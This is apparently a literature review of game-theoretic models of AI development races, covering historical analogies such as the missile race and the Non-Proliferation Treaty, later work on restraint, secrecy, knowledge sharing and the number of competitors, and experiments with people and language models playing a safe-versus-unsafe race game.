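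In the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. "Safety Not Guaranteed" argues that the United States took risks because it thought it was behind, and that credible information might have prevented the race. But the United States kept building after it discovered its lead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, whereas in the model a leader with such a large known advantage would have relaxed.

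"Safety Not Guaranteed" uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its example of a large capability gap that everyone can see. Most states without nuclear weapons know that they could not catch up, and accept peaceful nuclear technology instead of racing. Even countries with the technical ability to build a bomb, such as Argentina and Brazil, have held back, while North Korea, whose enmity is much higher, has not. But the treaty also offers technology to states that comply, and those that break it risk retaliation, so knowledge of the gap is only one possible reason why most states hold back.

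"Safety Not Guaranteed" uses the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 as its example of a small, public gap. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but the launch led him to revive a delayed American programme, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. This fits the prediction that close rivals speed up once they see each other's progress. It is weaker evidence about disaster risk because, as the paper acknowledges, the Space Race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

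South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race. "Safety Not Guaranteed" attributes the absence of a race partly to South Africa's rivals not knowing how far it had progressed. But it is not obvious which capable leader South Africa was close behind, since the two superpowers had had nuclear weapons for decades.

A fifth example, the race to build the atomic bomb, concerns decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the United States could predict fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It then increased spending enormously and, according to the paper, gave safety a smaller share. This sequence matches the model, but the United States had also entered the war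 in December 1941, which would have made the work more urgent anyway.

The authors present these cases as illustrations. The cases do not test the model, because the authors chose them and did not measure capability, decisiveness or disaster risk in any of them.

### Why the two models disagree about close races

In the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model, bitter rivals can become safer when a capable laggard catches up, whereas in the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model they are usually in the most danger when they can see that they are level. The results differ mainly because catching up allows a state to do different things in each model.

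For Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that catches up can compete more safely or wait for full mastery. In the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model, each state chooses its level of safety once, and there is no later period to wait for. Under public information, only the difference between the two states' capabilities matters, so two states with equally high capabilities take the same risks as two with equally low capabilities. A laggard that catches up has a better chance of overtaking, so both states cut safety.

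Luck also explains part of the difference. In the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model, a laggard can win despite knowing less, as in a race with low decisiveness. In the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model with m = 2, the laggard also takes the risks, while evenly matched states are completely safe.

The models are closer when enmity is moderate, where Stafford and colleagues also find that a tie can be riskier than a gap. For bitter rivals, much depends on how the laggard catches up. A laggard that catches up through its own research may also learn how to make the technology safer. If it steals a finished design, it may gain the capability without that understanding, and the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model is then probably the better guide.

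## How have other researchers used, tested and challenged the models?

Later work on AI races that mentions the two papers treats them as background. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) cite the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager article in part of one sentence, for showing how changes in "information structure" can promote cooperation. This description is loose, because states in the model never cooperate, and what they learn about each other can make them take more or less risk. Fudenberg and Koh describe the article more exactly, as a study of how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety, and list the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model beside it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites both papers in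 a single sentence.

None of these works examines either model in detail. The RAND report comes closest to policy because Abraham and colleagues wrote it for policymakers, but they base their advice on their own model.

### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out of the race

Stafford and Trager, two of the papers' own authors, extend the ideas in "The IAEA Solution", a draft from July 2022. They let a leader give knowledge away and let each state respond to what the other did in the past, both of which "Safety Not Guaranteed" leaves out.

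In each period of this game, a state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that permanently benefits it and harms its rival. Under the bargain that Stafford and Trager propose, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

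Paying the laggard to stay out sometimes works too, but the leader's advantage would keep growing, and the leader could stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to be a threat. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race.

In one of the draft's examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to race if the gap is one, and the leader prefers to keep its discoveries if the gap is three or more. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at every gap. The laggard would now accept it, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

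This complicates the advice in "Safety Not Guaranteed" to reduce enmity. In that model, fear of losing can only tempt a state to gamble, but when states can threaten to resume a race, that fear can also keep them in an agreement.

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain does not require perfect monitoring. For some parameter values, it holds even if the laggard can do research in secret, for example when transformative AI is probably far off or failures are very harmful. It can also hold if the leader can hide its discoveries, provided it shares one on a fixed schedule. But a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing to share when a discovery is due, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

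Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and starting in 1967 the superpowers revised it to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of the objectors were on a 1958 American intelligence list of countries that could build a bomb within a decade. Stafford and Trager think the superpowers made concessions because these countries were close behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the same treaty to illustrate the calming effect of a large, visible gap. Both accounts could be right if they apply to different countries.

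Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the historian Swango rejects the idea that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. They also cite studies that found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons. This suggests that shared knowledge could turn a weak state into a capable laggard. However, one of those studies also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

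### Do more competitors make a race riskier?

Both original models are mainly about two states. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which cites neither model, allows any number of players and finds that the danger is greatest with two.

In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past an unknown limit it causes a disaster for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, and anyone more careful gives up some chance of winning without reducing that risk. As a result, all players choose equal restraint in every pure-strategy equilibrium, even if some care much more about winning than others.

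In the two original models, leaders and laggards often take different risks. Polborn's players differ only in how much they value winning, so nobody starts with a lead. In the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model, each attempt adds its own danger, and in the basic Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model, only the winner's safety matters. In both, a state can therefore reduce the danger by being careful even when its rival is not.

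Two players are the worst case because each has the best chance of changing the result by loosening its restrictions slightly. As more players join, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, but a disaster is just as bad for the player who causes it. Suppose that the keenest player values victory at a tenth of what it would lose in a disaster, and that risk rises in proportion to recklessness. With Polborn's parameter for decisiveness set at 3, the lowest disaster risk possible in equilibrium is 6.7% for two players, 6.1% for three and 3.4% for ten. (These figures are calculated from the equilibrium condition. Polborn's simpler formula gives 2.6% for ten players, but it checks only small changes in behaviour, and at that level a player would gain by loosening its restrictions a lot.)

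Raising the decisiveness parameter to 30 increases the risk for two players to 42%, consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding on decisiveness. The benefit of extra players is less secure because maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, however many players there are. The benefit therefore depends on everyone coordinating on the safest equilibrium, much as risk compensation does in "Safety Not Guaranteed". Polborn also assumes that no player values victory more than it fears disaster.

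Polborn later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more likely to be disastrous if it arrives. Much of the difference arises because these firms must use resources to gain speed. Players in Polborn's earlier model can loosen restrictions without spending anything, and states in "Safety Not Guaranteed" never have to move money from safety to speed.

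Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. The desperate laggard in "Safety Not Guaranteed" also takes a gamble with a negative expected payoff, but because it would lose even more if its rival won.

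The effect of policies that limit computing power also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but according to UChicago Harris it may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise finds that total risk rises as laboratories are added, even in calibrated cases where each laboratory slows down. In an illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would lengthen that period to 69 months. However, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because none could get ahead.

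This seems to conflict with the danger that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find when rivals can see that they are level. But in their model, states can still pull ahead by cutting safety, while Gan's laboratories share every gain as soon as they make it. Revealing how capable a system is may therefore have a very different effect from sharing the knowledge needed to build it. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall short of the sharing in the model because they come late and leave some research private.

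### Can rivals slow down together?

The RAND model gives a simple condition for mutual restraint. Two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of AI development. If only one accelerates, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 1 − x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the greater danger. With payoffs of A for being first and B for being second, a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival when

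(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose being first is worth 10 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is 2. If the cost is 3, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If safety research reduces the cost to 1, both countries accelerate and each is worse off by 1 than under restraint. This is a simple form of the risk compensation in "Safety Not Guaranteed". It again depends on the countries coordinating on restraint when the cost is 3, because mutual acceleration is an equilibrium at any cost. Once one country accelerates, the other bears the full cost whatever it does, and holding back only lowers its chance of being first.

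Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. The two countries in their model are identical, so it cannot show whether a lead is dangerous. They leave private information to future work.

Fudenberg and Koh study restraint between firms that can change speed at any time, and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their question comes from proposals in 2026 to slow frontier AI until safety research catches up.

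When the hazard is high enough to sustain restraint, the leader usually slows down first. If the leader is at the limit of what current safety knowledge can handle, it advances only as fast as that knowledge grows, while its rival races to catch up. Once they are level, both keep to the safe pace. The leader gives up its advantage because it expects lasting safety, much as the leader in "Safety Not Guaranteed" sometimes waits because it expects a tie in which both sides show restraint.

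If the rival would race regardless, slowing down brings only a short period of safety. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an intermediate hazard, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down temporarily and 0.3448 if it races throughout. At a high enough hazard, even a temporary slowdown is worthwhile, so both firms racing permanently is no longer an equilibrium.

An important reason for this result is that a disaster ends each firm's own future profits. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concludes that a race to AGI can be halted only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves. Fudenberg and Koh's race also has no finish line, so a firm that slows down does not immediately lose everything to a slightly faster rival. The Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model has a single contest, which a small lead can decide.

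Secrecy makes restraint harder. In an extension, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its technology, so a firm can build up a hidden lead. The table gives the longest delay at which mutual restraint remains an equilibrium, for a constant hazard and the other parameters from the example above. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

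| Hazard when capability exceeds safety | Longest delay compatible with restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Transparency therefore matters most when hazards are intermediate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager view secrecy more favourably when a race is decisive, but the states in their model choose a safety level only once. Such a state can use information to learn how close the race is, but not to detect and respond to a broken promise.

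### Experiments with people and language models

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han provide some evidence on how people behave in such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They paired participants online, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

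The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but might suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. (The researchers added the 10% version after the original plan.)

The data supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

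The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that, when a participant was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048 with the participant's first-round choice included, and p = 0.113 without it). The effect also depended on the participant's own last move. After a participant had played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

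This experiment is only indirect evidence for the claim about capable laggards in "Safety Not Guaranteed". It did not vary enmity. That is a bigger problem than the setback being private, since Stafford, Trager and Dafoe obtain the same main results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The experiment also did not assign leads at random, so participants' positions resulted partly from their own earlier choices.

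The rules also gave players who had fallen behind an incentive that is missing from the Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment each round without risk. Players who chose Unsafe after falling behind may therefore not have been making a desperate attempt to win.

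*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports a version of the game played by language models. In the first five rounds of two-player races, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time, but individuals differed from one another much more than repeated runs of most models did.

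Position in the race had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as very tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading or tied (63%).

It is also unclear how well the language models kept track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. If a model has not worked out whether it is behind, its choices cannot be a response to its position, so they are weak evidence of how a government would behave when behind.
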